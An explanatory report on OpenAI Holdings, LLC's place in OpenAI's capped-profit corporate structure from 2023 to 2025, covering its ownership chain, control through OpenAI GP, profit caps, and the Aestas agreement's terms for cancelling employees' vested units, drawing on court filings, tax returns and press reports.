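# OpenAI Holdings, LLC and its place in OpenAI's capped-profit structure

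## Identifying OpenAI Holdings among OpenAI's companies

OpenAI Holdings, LLC is a Delaware company in the corporate group behind ChatGPT. From March 2023 to October 2025, the charity that founded OpenAI, OpenAI's employees and its investors held their interests in OpenAI Global, LLC through OpenAI Holdings. OpenAI Global was the business in which investors could take a share of profits, and Microsoft had a direct stake in it. Most of the public evidence about OpenAI Holdings comes from lawsuits that name it as a defendant, and some of that evidence is much more reliable than the rest.

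### The for-profit arm of 2019

The nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. was formed on 8 December 2015 with the stated purpose of funding AI research and development for the public's benefit. By 2017 its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Musk left the board in 2018 and sued OpenAI in 2024. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed the founders' worry about capital among the undisputed facts of that case in a ruling available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

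OpenAI (2025) gave a fuller account in its counterclaims against Musk. Computing power would cost billions of dollars a year, and richer companies were competing for the same few researchers. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion. A charity has no shares to sell, so its donors can expect no return. OpenAI therefore created a subsidiary, OpenAI L.P., which it announced on 11 March 2019. Investors and employees could receive the subsidiary's profits up to a fixed cap, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July.

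Musk (2025), in *Second Amended Complaint*, gave a different motive for the same events, alleging that OpenAI's leaders used the for-profit companies to loot the charity. The two sides still largely agree on when the companies were created.

### Members, managers and units

OpenAI L.P. was a limited partnership, a form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money. From 2023, the relevant companies are mostly limited liability companies (LLCs). Filing a short certificate with the state creates a Delaware LLC, but a private contract, the LLC agreement, sets its working rules. An LLC's owners, called members, can be people, charities or other companies, so one LLC can own another.

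An LLC's agreement can put a manager in charge who owns little or none of the company. It can also divide the members' interests into units. OpenAI gave its employees units, each a share of future profits, instead of the stock that most technology companies would have given.

A Delaware LLC's certificate of formation only has to give the company's name and the details of its registered office and agent. The members' names and the LLC agreement can stay private. Musk complained that OpenAI had chosen types of company that mostly escape public disclosure. His complaint is partisan, but nobody can look up the members of OpenAI Holdings in Delaware's public register.

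### When each company began

The formation dates are the best-established facts about the group. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, gave one for nearly every OpenAI company he was suing, and repeated the dates in later versions. A defendant in a US civil case must admit or deny each allegation in a complaint. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted every formation date in the table below.

| Company | Formed | Other names |
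|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | 8 December 2015 | OpenAI Foundation from October 2025 |
| OpenAI L.P. | 19 September 2018 | SummerSafe, L.P. at first; OpenAI OpCo, LLC from 23 January 2023 |
| OpenAI GP, L.L.C. | 19 September 2018 | |
| Aestas, LLC | 19 September 2018 | |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | 28 December 2022 | |
| Aestas Management Company, LLC | 10 February 2023 | formerly OpenAI Holdings, LP |
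| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | 17 March 2023 | |

OpenAI Holdings did not exist in 2019, in 2021 when Microsoft invested again, or in January 2023 when Microsoft agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI Global. A chart that shows it as part of the original capped-profit structure places it four years too early. The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI told the court in April 2025 that the capped-profit structure of 2019 "remains in place today". Returns were still capped and a nonprofit was still in control, but OpenAI had by then replaced or rearranged the companies that carried out this arrangement.

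OpenAI OpCo has a 2018 formation date and a 2023 name because it is OpenAI L.P. after a conversion, which changes a company's legal form without starting a new company. One denial in OpenAI's response can make the two look like separate companies. Musk gave the same two dates for OpenAI L.P. and OpenAI OpCo in separate paragraphs. OpenAI admitted the dates for OpenAI L.P. and denied them for OpenAI OpCo, although its own counterclaims, in the same document, give those dates for OpenAI OpCo. The denial is probably a matter of wording and casts no real doubt on the conversion.

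### Why OpenAI reorganized in 2023

The clearest statement of a reason comes from a year earlier, in February 2022, when Altman sent Microsoft a plan for reorganizing the group. He wrote that its "unusual structure", meaning a nonprofit in control of an LLC, was causing difficulties as OpenAI became more commercial. One objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to reduce "private benefit risk", a reference to the rule that a tax-exempt charity must not serve private interests. The companies of 2023 did not achieve this, since the nonprofit still controlled the business through OpenAI GP.

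In the ruling FindLaw published, Judge Gonzalez Rogers described OpenAI Global as "a replacement vehicle to OpenAI LP" in which investors could hold an economic interest. This explains why OpenAI needed OpenAI Global in time for Microsoft's $10 billion, but not why OpenAI Holdings followed eleven weeks later. The most likely reason, inferred from the finished structure, is that Microsoft held its stake in OpenAI Global, so a separate company above it could combine the interests of everyone else.

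OpenAI may have added this layer as an afterthought. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned online digest of the lawsuit, cites a 2026 pretrial statement for the claim that Aestas, LLC, which held employees' interests, joined OpenAI Global directly on 23 January 2023. If that is right, Aestas moved up a level once OpenAI Holdings existed. The digest is too weak a source to settle the matter, and anyone relying on the point would need to check the pretrial statement.

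### The ownership chain before October 2025

From the nonprofit down to the operating company, the chain ran as follows:

1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit
2. OpenAI Holdings, LLC, which also had other members
3. OAI Corporation, an LLC until September 2023
4. OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft also had a stake
5. OpenAI OpCo, LLC, formerly OpenAI L.P.

The company that had been OpenAI's new for-profit arm in 2019 was now at the bottom of the group's structure. According to Musk, it still housed much of OpenAI's research and development, and the US Patent and Trademark Office listed it as the owner of most of the group's registered intellectual property.

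Many charts leave out OAI Corporation and draw OpenAI Global directly beneath OpenAI Holdings. This is adequate for a rough picture, but in the filings OpenAI Holdings owns OpenAI Global only indirectly. The evidence for this part of the chain is an allegation in The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023), which opened its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. HackerNoon's *The Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI* reproduces the relevant paragraphs. The newspaper alleged that the nonprofit had a majority stake in OpenAI Global through OpenAI Holdings and OAI Corporation, and that OpenAI Holdings was OAI Corporation's sole member. For the last link, from OpenAI Global to OpenAI OpCo, Musk relied on an earlier filing in his own case, docket number 18, which appears to be a disclosure of the companies' owners.

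Federal courts require such disclosures so that judges can spot conflicts of interest. A corporate party must name its parent and any publicly traded company that owns 10% or more of its stock. OpenAI filed a revised disclosure on 5 November 2025, which Domdomegg quotes at length in *OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart on Wikimedia Commons. In it, OpenAI again placed OAI Corporation under OpenAI Holdings, and OpenAI OpCo under OpenAI Global. But OpenAI filed it eight days after the recapitalization, when it had already changed the top of the ownership structure, so the filing cannot prove who owned what in 2023 or 2024. The chart's arrows also show the later structure, so they need the same caution. Its notes are most useful as an index to the original filings.

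The November disclosure is better evidence for a past event, OAI Corporation's conversion from an LLC in September 2023. The same company was still being called "OAI Corporation, LLC" after the conversion. The New York Times sued it under that name three months later, OpenAI's own lawyers used the name in April 2025, and it appears in Judge Gonzalez Rogers's list of defendants from January 2026.

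### Names that look alike

OpenAI Holdings, LLC and OpenAI Holdings, LP are different companies. The limited partnership became Aestas Management Company, LLC, according to an email from OpenAI. The email told former employees that they might have held vested units (units they had already earned) in "Aestas Management Company, LLC (f/k/a [formerly known as] OpenAI Holdings, LP)". Domdomegg traces the quotation to a post on X by Andrew Carr.

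OpenAI has admitted that Aestas Management Company dates from 10 February 2023, which could be when the partnership started or when it converted into an LLC. Either way, the company is not an earlier version of OpenAI Holdings, LLC, which was formed five weeks later and has its own place in the structure.

Aestas, LLC is older than both, with the same formation date as OpenAI L.P. According to HackerNoon's text of the New York Times complaint, its sole member was Aestas Management Company, and it was in turn a member of OpenAI Holdings. An employee's interest therefore passed through two companies before it reached OpenAI Holdings:

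- the employee held units in Aestas Management Company;
- Aestas Management Company owned Aestas, LLC;
- Aestas, LLC was a member of OpenAI Holdings, LLC.

A document from early 2023 that mentions an employee's units in "OpenAI Holdings" may well mean the limited partnership, two levels above the LLC. The distinction has legal consequences because each company has its own agreement. The published terms that let OpenAI cancel employees' vested units belong to the Aestas side of the structure, where employees held those units, not to OpenAI Holdings' agreement.

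### Who the members were

OpenAI's structure chart from before the recapitalization showed the holding company as owned by the nonprofit, employees and investors. The New York Times alleged in December 2023 that OpenAI Holdings had only two members, the nonprofit and Aestas, LLC. In his federal complaint of August 2024, Musk alleged that it had "multiple members including Aestas, LLC and various individuals".

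The sources disagree less than they appear to, because OpenAI's chart showed who benefited, while the two complaints concern legal membership. Employees could be owners in the chart's sense without being members of OpenAI Holdings, because they held their units higher in the ownership structure. Musk did not mention the nonprofit, but his word "including" does not rule it out.

The two complaints are harder to reconcile on individual members. If the nonprofit and Aestas, LLC were the only members, no individual was a member. The allegations could both be accurate if individuals joined between December 2023 and August 2024, but neither complaint gives evidence of that. The investors in OpenAI's chart also fit the newspaper's version only if they held their interests through the Aestas companies, while they could fit Musk's version more easily.

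The safest reading is that the nonprofit and Aestas, LLC were both members of OpenAI Holdings. OpenAI's own chart and the newspaper's allegation both support the nonprofit's membership, and two plaintiffs in separate suits named Aestas, LLC. Musk alleged that individuals were also direct members, but he did not name them. Their identity would matter to his case because he alleged in 2025 that Altman held equity in OpenAI, either personally or through a company Altman owned or controlled. Altman has repeatedly denied owning any. Musk made the claim "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but do not know at first hand.

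## Following control and profit through OpenAI Holdings

Membership in OpenAI Holdings gave the members, whoever they were, a claim on capped profits but no power to run OpenAI. The nonprofit had that power through OpenAI GP.

### How the board's decisions reached the business

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states that the nonprofit's only members were its directors, who elected the board. Investors and employees could not vote for directors.

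The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP. In its April 2025 court answer, OpenAI admitted that OpenAI GP managed OpenAI Global and Aestas Management Company, and that it had managed OpenAI OpCo. OpenAI also admitted that OpenAI Global had only two members, Microsoft and OAI Corporation. OpenAI GP therefore managed OpenAI Global without being a member. The nonprofit's board could make changes at OpenAI Global by directing OpenAI GP to act under OpenAI Global's LLC agreement.

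While investigating whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the LLC agreement that Microsoft entered into in January 2023. The agreement is almost certainly OpenAI Global's, because Microsoft was a member of that company, although the CMA used "OpenAI" as its label for OpenAI OpCo. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), members could vote only on typical investor protections, which usually means changes that could damage their own stake. OpenAI GP controlled strategy, management and daily operations.

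Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, argued to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that managing OpenAI Global gave the nonprofit more power than owning a majority of an ordinary company would have. Stockholders mostly elect directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, while a manager runs the company. The nonprofit could therefore control OpenAI Global however small its share of the profits was.

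### Who managed OpenAI Holdings

The court answer does not establish who managed OpenAI Holdings, because Musk's paragraph on the company named no manager for OpenAI to admit or deny. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) does not establish this either. OpenAI GP signed that agreement as manager of Aestas, LLC, which was only one member of OpenAI Holdings.

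The best evidence is in Schedule R of the 2024 tax return, where the nonprofit had to list its related organizations. The nonprofit named OpenAI GP as the "direct controlling entity" of OpenAI Holdings and answered "Yes" in the column headed "General or managing partner?" The column refers to partners because OpenAI Holdings was taxable as a partnership. OpenAI GP counted as part of the nonprofit for tax purposes, so the answer is consistent with OpenAI GP managing the company on the nonprofit's behalf.

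The nonprofit gave the same two answers for OpenAI Global and Aestas, LLC, and other documents confirm that OpenAI GP managed both, so it very likely managed OpenAI Holdings too. The schedule contains at least one error. It lists California as the legal domicile of OpenAI GP and OpenAI Holdings, although OpenAI has admitted in court that both are Delaware companies. This error has no bearing on who controlled them. Only OpenAI Holdings' LLC agreement, which OpenAI has not published, could show for certain who managed it.

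### The mission before profit

OpenAI's agreements changed a manager's usual duty to look after the members' financial interests. On the cover of the Aestas agreement, OpenAI told members that the company's duties to the nonprofit's mission and charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". It also said that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all of OpenAI Global's cash flow in research without owing members anything.

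*Not For Private Gain* quoted the same clause from the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial LLC. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) quoted a blunter warning from the agreement of the company in which Microsoft had invested: investors should view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI Holdings' agreement probably had a similar clause. The nonprofit said in its tax return that it required its for-profit subsidiaries to put its charitable purposes ahead of maximizing other participants' profits. It listed this among the steps it had taken to protect its tax exemption.

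The clause made it hard for a member to argue that OpenAI GP had wronged them by spending on safety or research instead of paying out profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the mission if the nonprofit's directors neglected its charitable purpose, but the clause gave members no way to do so.

The signature page of the Aestas agreement shows how little members had to do with running the company. Altman signed once for OpenAI GP as manager and again for the members, because OpenAI GP held a power of attorney to act for them.

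### November 2023 as a test of control

Altman signed the Aestas agreement as chief executive of OpenAI GP. Seven months later, the board used its authority against him. It then had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held senior positions at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent of it. The CMA gave this account of what followed:

- **17 November:** The board dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman as a director. It gave Microsoft no notice.
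- **19 November:** Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab.
- **20 November:** A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.
- **21 November:** Microsoft publicly offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, that Toner and McCauley would resign, and that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join the board.

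The changes took effect on 29 November. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The board's control was legally effective. The board dismissed the head of a business reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion without asking Microsoft, the largest investor, or holding a vote of members in any of the companies. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote that could stop the dismissal.

But the employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argued that the staff's protest letter would have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from OpenAI's high valuation. This is a reasonable doubt about their motives, but it does not weaken their threat, because the board would have controlled much less if OpenAI had lost its researchers.

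Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time and had a broad license to its technology, so it could probably have continued much of the work with the same people. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence its policy, but later gave the regulator examples of how Microsoft had used its potential sources of influence over OpenAI. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence", but not control.

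The crisis changed the board's membership without changing its legal powers. Microsoft gained the right to a non-voting observer in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) still described itself as "overseen and controlled" by the nonprofit.

### How profit would have reached the members

As a member of OpenAI Global, Microsoft was due distributions directly from that company. The other owners were further away:

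1. OpenAI Global would divide a distribution between Microsoft and OAI Corporation.
2. OAI Corporation would pay any tax it owed and could pass the rest to OpenAI Holdings, its sole owner.
3. OpenAI Holdings would pay its own members, including the nonprofit and Aestas, LLC.
4. Aestas, LLC would pass its share to Aestas Management Company, where employees held their units.

OAI Corporation probably stood between OpenAI Holdings and the business for tax reasons. An LLC taxed as a partnership passes its income and activities through to its members, which can cause problems for a charity. An ordinary corporation does not pass them through. In its tax return, the nonprofit said it had set up a structure in which the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through" to it. OAI Corporation was taxable as an ordinary corporation, so its position in the structure fits that description.

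In its court answer, OpenAI also admitted Musk's allegation that some individuals were direct members of OpenAI Holdings. OpenAI did not name them, but denied that Altman held equity in the group.

Microsoft also had income from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, under which the two companies shared revenue from the use of OpenAI's technology. The CMA described this arrangement separately from Microsoft's capped return as an investor.

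Neither company has published the order in which OpenAI Global had to pay its members. Microsoft might have been entitled to recover its investment before OAI Corporation received anything, or the two might have been paid at the same time. The amount left for OpenAI Holdings would have depended on that order and on whether OpenAI distributed any profit at all. When OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit structure, it said that only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

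Under the Aestas agreement, employees could also get cash by selling vested units in tender offers, which are organized sales to approved buyers. OpenAI GP, as manager, set the price and decided who could take part.

### The profit caps

OpenAI set the cap for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each partner's cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower caps. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, according to an April letter from Not For Private Gain (2025).

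| Who held the interest | Cap | Where OpenAI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| First-round investors | 100 times their investment | Originally in OpenAI L.P.'s agreements with its partners; its place after 2023 is not public |
| Later investors | Expected to be lower; no confirmed figures | Not public |
| Microsoft | A multiple of its investment; no confirmed figure | From 2023, almost certainly in OpenAI Global's LLC agreement |
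| Employees | Capped; no confirmed figure | Not confirmed |

The 100-times cap can't be assumed to apply to every investor. Microsoft first invested in July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced that cap, and the CMA described Microsoft's cap without giving its multiple. *Highlights musk v altman openai*, an online digest of material from the lawsuit, puts the limit on Microsoft's first $1 billion at $500 billion. That would be 500 times the investment, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's expectation that caps would fall. The $500 billion figure needs checking against the original filing.

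In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion by issuing convertible interests, which investors can exchange for another kind of stake. *Not For Private Gain* cited reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on OpenAI removing its profit cap. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, and according to its page *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary stock in the new company.

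### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, someone invests $10 million under a 100-times cap and is due 10% of all distributions. Their total payout is that 10% or $1 billion (100 × $10 million), whichever is smaller.

| Total distributed | 10% share before the cap | Investor keeps | Excess to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
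| $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

Until distributions reach $10 billion, the cap makes no difference. After that, the investor's 10% share of any further distributions goes to the nonprofit. With a cap of 20 times the investment, the investor could receive only $200 million, and the nonprofit would start receiving that share once distributions passed $2 billion.

The example leaves out taxes and any rule that one owner be paid before another. It also includes only one investor's returns above the cap. The nonprofit could receive more through its own interest and from other investors' returns above their caps.

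Excess profit from Microsoft's stake would probably have reached the nonprofit through OpenAI Holdings. The nonprofit was not a member of OpenAI Global, so it could not receive distributions from that company as a member. Unless the agreement gave it a separate right to payment, the money would have gone to OAI Corporation and then through OpenAI Holdings to the nonprofit.

### What the nonprofit reported for 2024

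The nonprofit described its own share most clearly in a note to Schedule R. It said it had "a small investment interest" in the capped-profit companies, received in return for the assets it originally contributed, and was entitled to all profits distributed above the caps. In the entry for OpenAI Holdings, it left blank the columns for its share of income, share of assets and percentage ownership.

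For 2024, the nonprofit reported that the companies had allocated it no income or loss. A company taxed as a partnership can allocate profit or loss to its members without paying them cash, so this is a broader claim than that the nonprofit received no payout. The nonprofit's total revenue that year was $691,271, almost all of it investment income. The CMA put the business's revenue at about $3.5 billion.

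The nonprofit's balance sheet was also small, with total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024. That figure is a poor guide to what its interest in OpenAI was worth. Most of the value came from its right to profits above the caps, which it would receive only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

The "small" interest described in the tax return seems to conflict with The New York Times' allegation that the nonprofit had a majority stake in OpenAI Global through OpenAI Holdings. The newspaper may have credited the nonprofit with everything OpenAI Holdings owned, including what belonged to employees and investors. The tax return is better evidence of the nonprofit's own economic interest, but it doesn't give a percentage.

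## Reading the terms that let OpenAI cancel employees' units

Employees could share in capped profits only while they held their units, and OpenAI had several ways to take units back. The published terms come from the LLC agreement of Aestas, LLC, dated 10 April 2023, about three and a half weeks after OpenAI formed OpenAI Holdings. Former employees gave the agreement to the news site Vox, which in May 2024 published the cover, most of the section on transfers and withdrawals, and the signature page. The rest of the agreement, which runs to more than 50 pages, remains private.

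"The Company" in this agreement means Aestas, LLC, so any choice left to the company was OpenAI GP's to make as manager.

### How an employee's units led to OpenAI Holdings

Employees held units in Aestas Management Company, one level above Aestas, LLC. The rules about a member leaving Aestas, LLC, if read literally, would not have affected an employee who resigned. OpenAI therefore applied the rules on a "Look Through Basis", which treated the employees behind Aestas Management Company as if they were members. When one of them left, Aestas Management Company gave up only the part of its interest that matched that person's units.

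Aestas, LLC was a member of OpenAI Holdings. When an employee forfeited unvested units, Aestas divided the profit already credited to those units among its other members. A cancellation might also have changed Aestas's share of OpenAI Holdings, depending on OpenAI Holdings' agreement. The Aestas pages do not show what that agreement said, or what could happen to the individuals who were direct members of OpenAI Holdings.

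The trial of Musk's lawsuit, which began in April 2026, was a good chance for OpenAI Holdings' agreement to become public. Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, in The Verge, listed the exhibits as the court released them. Neither the OpenAI Holdings agreement nor the Aestas one is among the exhibits released on 29 and 30 April. The closest match is a 2018 term sheet for investors in OpenAI L.P., described in TechYes' copy of the list, *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. That term sheet is more than four years older than OpenAI Holdings. The next place to look for the agreement is among the exhibits released from 1 May onward.

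### Required withdrawal

Quitting a job at OpenAI did not automatically end a person's membership under the Aestas agreement. Members needed the company's consent to withdraw, but clause 7.3(b) let the company force them out, wholly or partly, in any of these situations:

- Neither the member nor the member's "Family Affiliates" still worked for OpenAI OpCo or an affiliate.
- The company decided in good faith that keeping the member on undiminished terms would seriously harm its interests or an affiliate's, or there was "Cause" to remove the member.
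- The member had used or disclosed information in breach of the agreement.
- The membership would break the law or create serious legal, tax or regulatory burdens. Here the company first had to consult the member and allow a reasonable time, which did not have to exceed 30 days, to fix the problem.
- The member had joined through a prohibited transfer or had breached certain promises made on joining.
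- The member had more than ten beneficial owners without the company's consent.

An ordinary resignation fits the first situation. In a standard exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that the manager of Aestas Management Company "hereby deems you a 'Withdrawn Member'" from the last day of employment, but did not specify which situation applied.

A withdrawn member could still receive distributions on any remaining units, but had no vote and no right to see the company's books. Withdrawal did not entitle anyone to a payout. A former employee who suspected an underpayment could hire an accounting firm to check, at most once a year and at their own expense. The firm could tell them only whether they had received everything they were owed.

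### Vesting and the release of claims

Under clause 7.5(b), a quarter of an employee's units vested one year after OpenAI issued them, and the rest vested in equal monthly installments over the next three years. The company could agree on a different schedule with any member. When someone left, Aestas, LLC automatically cancelled their unvested units, which is normal for employee equity.

Clause 7.5(c) went much further, because it applied to units that had already vested. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against Aestas, LLC and its other members, covering everything related to the company up to the day they left. An employee who didn't sign lost every unit, retroactive to the day they left, and had to return any distributions received since then. If a distribution was in property that had since lost value, they had to make up the difference in cash.

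The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but Aestas, LLC could not require it to reduce the employee's rights to:

- indemnification under the agreement, which usually means having the company cover certain legal costs and liabilities;
- distributions that were due by the day of leaving and that the company had failed to pay through gross negligence or willful misconduct;
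- legal remedies for anything that happened after the day of leaving.

The protection for unpaid distributions was narrow. If Aestas, LLC had missed a payment through an ordinary mistake, it could still ask the employee to give up their claim to that payment.

### Retroactive cancellation

Members who signed the release could still lose their vested units. Clause 7.5(d) let Aestas, LLC cancel all of a member's units if it had removed the member for cause, for harm to its interests, for a prohibited transfer or broken promise, or for having too many beneficial owners. The cancellation was backdated to the conduct that led to the removal, which could be long before the person left, and the member had to return any distributions received since that date.

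According to Vox, this clause covered any employee whom OpenAI dismissed. The wording is narrower, because the listed reasons do not include the end of employment. But OpenAI GP could decide that a dismissed employee's continued membership would seriously harm OpenAI, and it only had to decide this in good faith. The list also omits unauthorized disclosure, although OpenAI GP could probably have treated a serious leak as harmful to OpenAI's interests.

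It is less clear whether Aestas, LLC could use clause 7.5(d) against someone who had resigned normally and criticized OpenAI a year later. The clause applied to people removed for the listed reasons, but this person would already have withdrawn because their job had ended. Former employees whose exit letters gave no reason for the withdrawal could be less sure whether the clause applied to them.

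### Buyouts and tender offers

Clause 7.8(g) let Aestas, LLC buy out a former employee at any time for cash equal to the fair market value of their interest. The former employee could not refuse a buyout or demand one. This was much less harsh than cancellation, but it could deprive someone of later growth in the interest's value. The units were also hard to value, since their worth depended on profits OpenAI might never make.

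Clause 7.9 gave OpenAI GP power over tender offers, which could affect even people who kept all their units. Members could not transfer their interests without the company's consent, so an approved sale was the main way to turn units into cash before OpenAI paid out profits. By excluding someone from tender offers, OpenAI GP could make their vested units almost useless to them for years.

### A worked example

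An employee receives 1,000 units on their first day and resigns after exactly 30 months. After a year, 250 units have vested. The other 750 vest over 36 months, or about 20.83 a month, so another 375 vest in the next 18 months. The employee leaves with 625 vested units, and Aestas, LLC cancels the 375 unvested units.

| What happens next | Units kept | Effect on the former employee |
|---|---|---|
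| They sign the release within 60 days | 625 | They can receive future distributions |
| They don't sign within 60 days | 0, from the day of leaving | They must return any distributions received since that day |
| They sign, but OpenAI GP leaves them out of a tender offer | 625 | They get no cash from that sale |
| They sign, and Aestas, LLC buys them out | 0 | They receive the fair market value of 625 units |

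If Aestas, LLC had instead removed the employee for misconduct in month 20, and OpenAI GP had chosen to apply clause 7.5(d), the employee would have lost the 625 units even after signing a release. The employee would also have had to return any distributions received since month 20.

Business Insider reported that OpenAI's standard pay included a base salary of $300,000 and a grant of units worth around $500,000 a year. On those figures, units made up more than 60% of an employee's pay.

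### What OpenAI asked employees to sign

The public learned about these terms through two reports by the journalist Kelsey Piper. On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity.

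Piper's second report, on 22 May, included the exit papers. Under the exit letter, employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The letter cited their unit grant agreements as the source of this rule, so the requirement appeared in more than one contract. Unlike OpenAI's email to former employees, the letter listed "OpenAI Holdings, LP" as a former name of Aestas LLC.

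The release that OpenAI supplied was much broader than the one described in the Aestas agreement. It was a contract with OpenAI OpCo, the employer, and covered claims about pay, discrimination, wrongful termination and whistleblowing, except those that the law does not allow people to waive. It also contained several promises about the future:

- The employee would not make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
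- The employee would keep the terms secret from everyone except immediate family and professional advisers, unless the law required disclosure.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity the employee had kept by signing, along with its legal fees.

The promise not to disparage OpenAI had no end date, which supports Piper's description of it as lifelong. A true statement could breach it, though its wording did not ban all criticism. Someone with millions of dollars at stake would have had good reason to stay silent.

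OpenAI offered nothing new in exchange for these promises, since employees who signed only kept units that had already vested. OpenAI could argue that the Aestas agreement allowed it to add the promises, because the release had to be in a form acceptable to the company. The employee had the better argument on the wording, because the agreement called for a release of past claims, while a promise not to disparage OpenAI restricts future speech. But anyone who refused to sign on that basis risked losing their units if they were wrong.

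### Deadlines and pressure

The Aestas agreement allowed employees 60 days to sign the release, but OpenAI's version became void if they did not sign it within seven. OpenAI could have issued a new copy within the 60 days, but employees had no assurance that it would. When one asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

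One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He could therefore have kept all his units but been unable to sell them. OpenAI later told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise that refusing to sign would have no effect.

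### Altman's denial and his signature

On 18 May, the day after the first report, Altman apologized on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had a provision about cancelling equity, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox's second report showed that OpenAI had threatened employees' equity, but did not identify anyone whose vested units the company had cancelled.

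Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to accept because his name appears in all three signature blocks of the Aestas agreement. Gizmodo took the leaked documents as a sign that he knew about the threats. But the release clause is on page 51, and executives often sign long legal documents without reading them in full. His signature proves that he approved the agreement and was responsible for it, but not that he had read the clause or knew how staff were using it.

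Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Fortune's account does not include a document that would settle whether Altman lied.

The evidence against Jason Kwon is more direct. As general counsel, he signed the exit letter for OpenAI GP, a short document that contains the 60-day threat in plain language. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, also signed the letter, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap signed the release. Kwon told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

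### What OpenAI gave up in May 2024

OpenAI told former employees in writing on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from their promises not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would remove such promises from its standard exit papers.

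In the letter, OpenAI clearly gave up the power to cancel vested units over a missing release. Since OpenAI promised not to cancel "any" vested units, the letter also appears to cover retroactive cancellation under clause 7.5(d). Former employees could use that wording against OpenAI if it tried to rely on the old terms, but the letter was a promise about OpenAI's conduct and did not change the Aestas agreement.

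Aestas, LLC could still cancel unvested units when someone left, and it could still buy out former employees at fair market value, because a forced purchase is not a cancellation. OpenAI GP could still decide who took part in tender offers. Piper argued that OpenAI should promise not to exclude people for criticizing it or refusing to sign, but the letter's promise about cancellation did not cover this, so a former employee who wanted to sell still depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

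### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's employment contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces rules protecting people who report possible violations of securities law. Their law firm summarized the allegations in July in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It alleged that OpenAI had:

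- failed to exempt reports to the SEC from its non-disparagement terms;
- required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- required secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law;
- made employees give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

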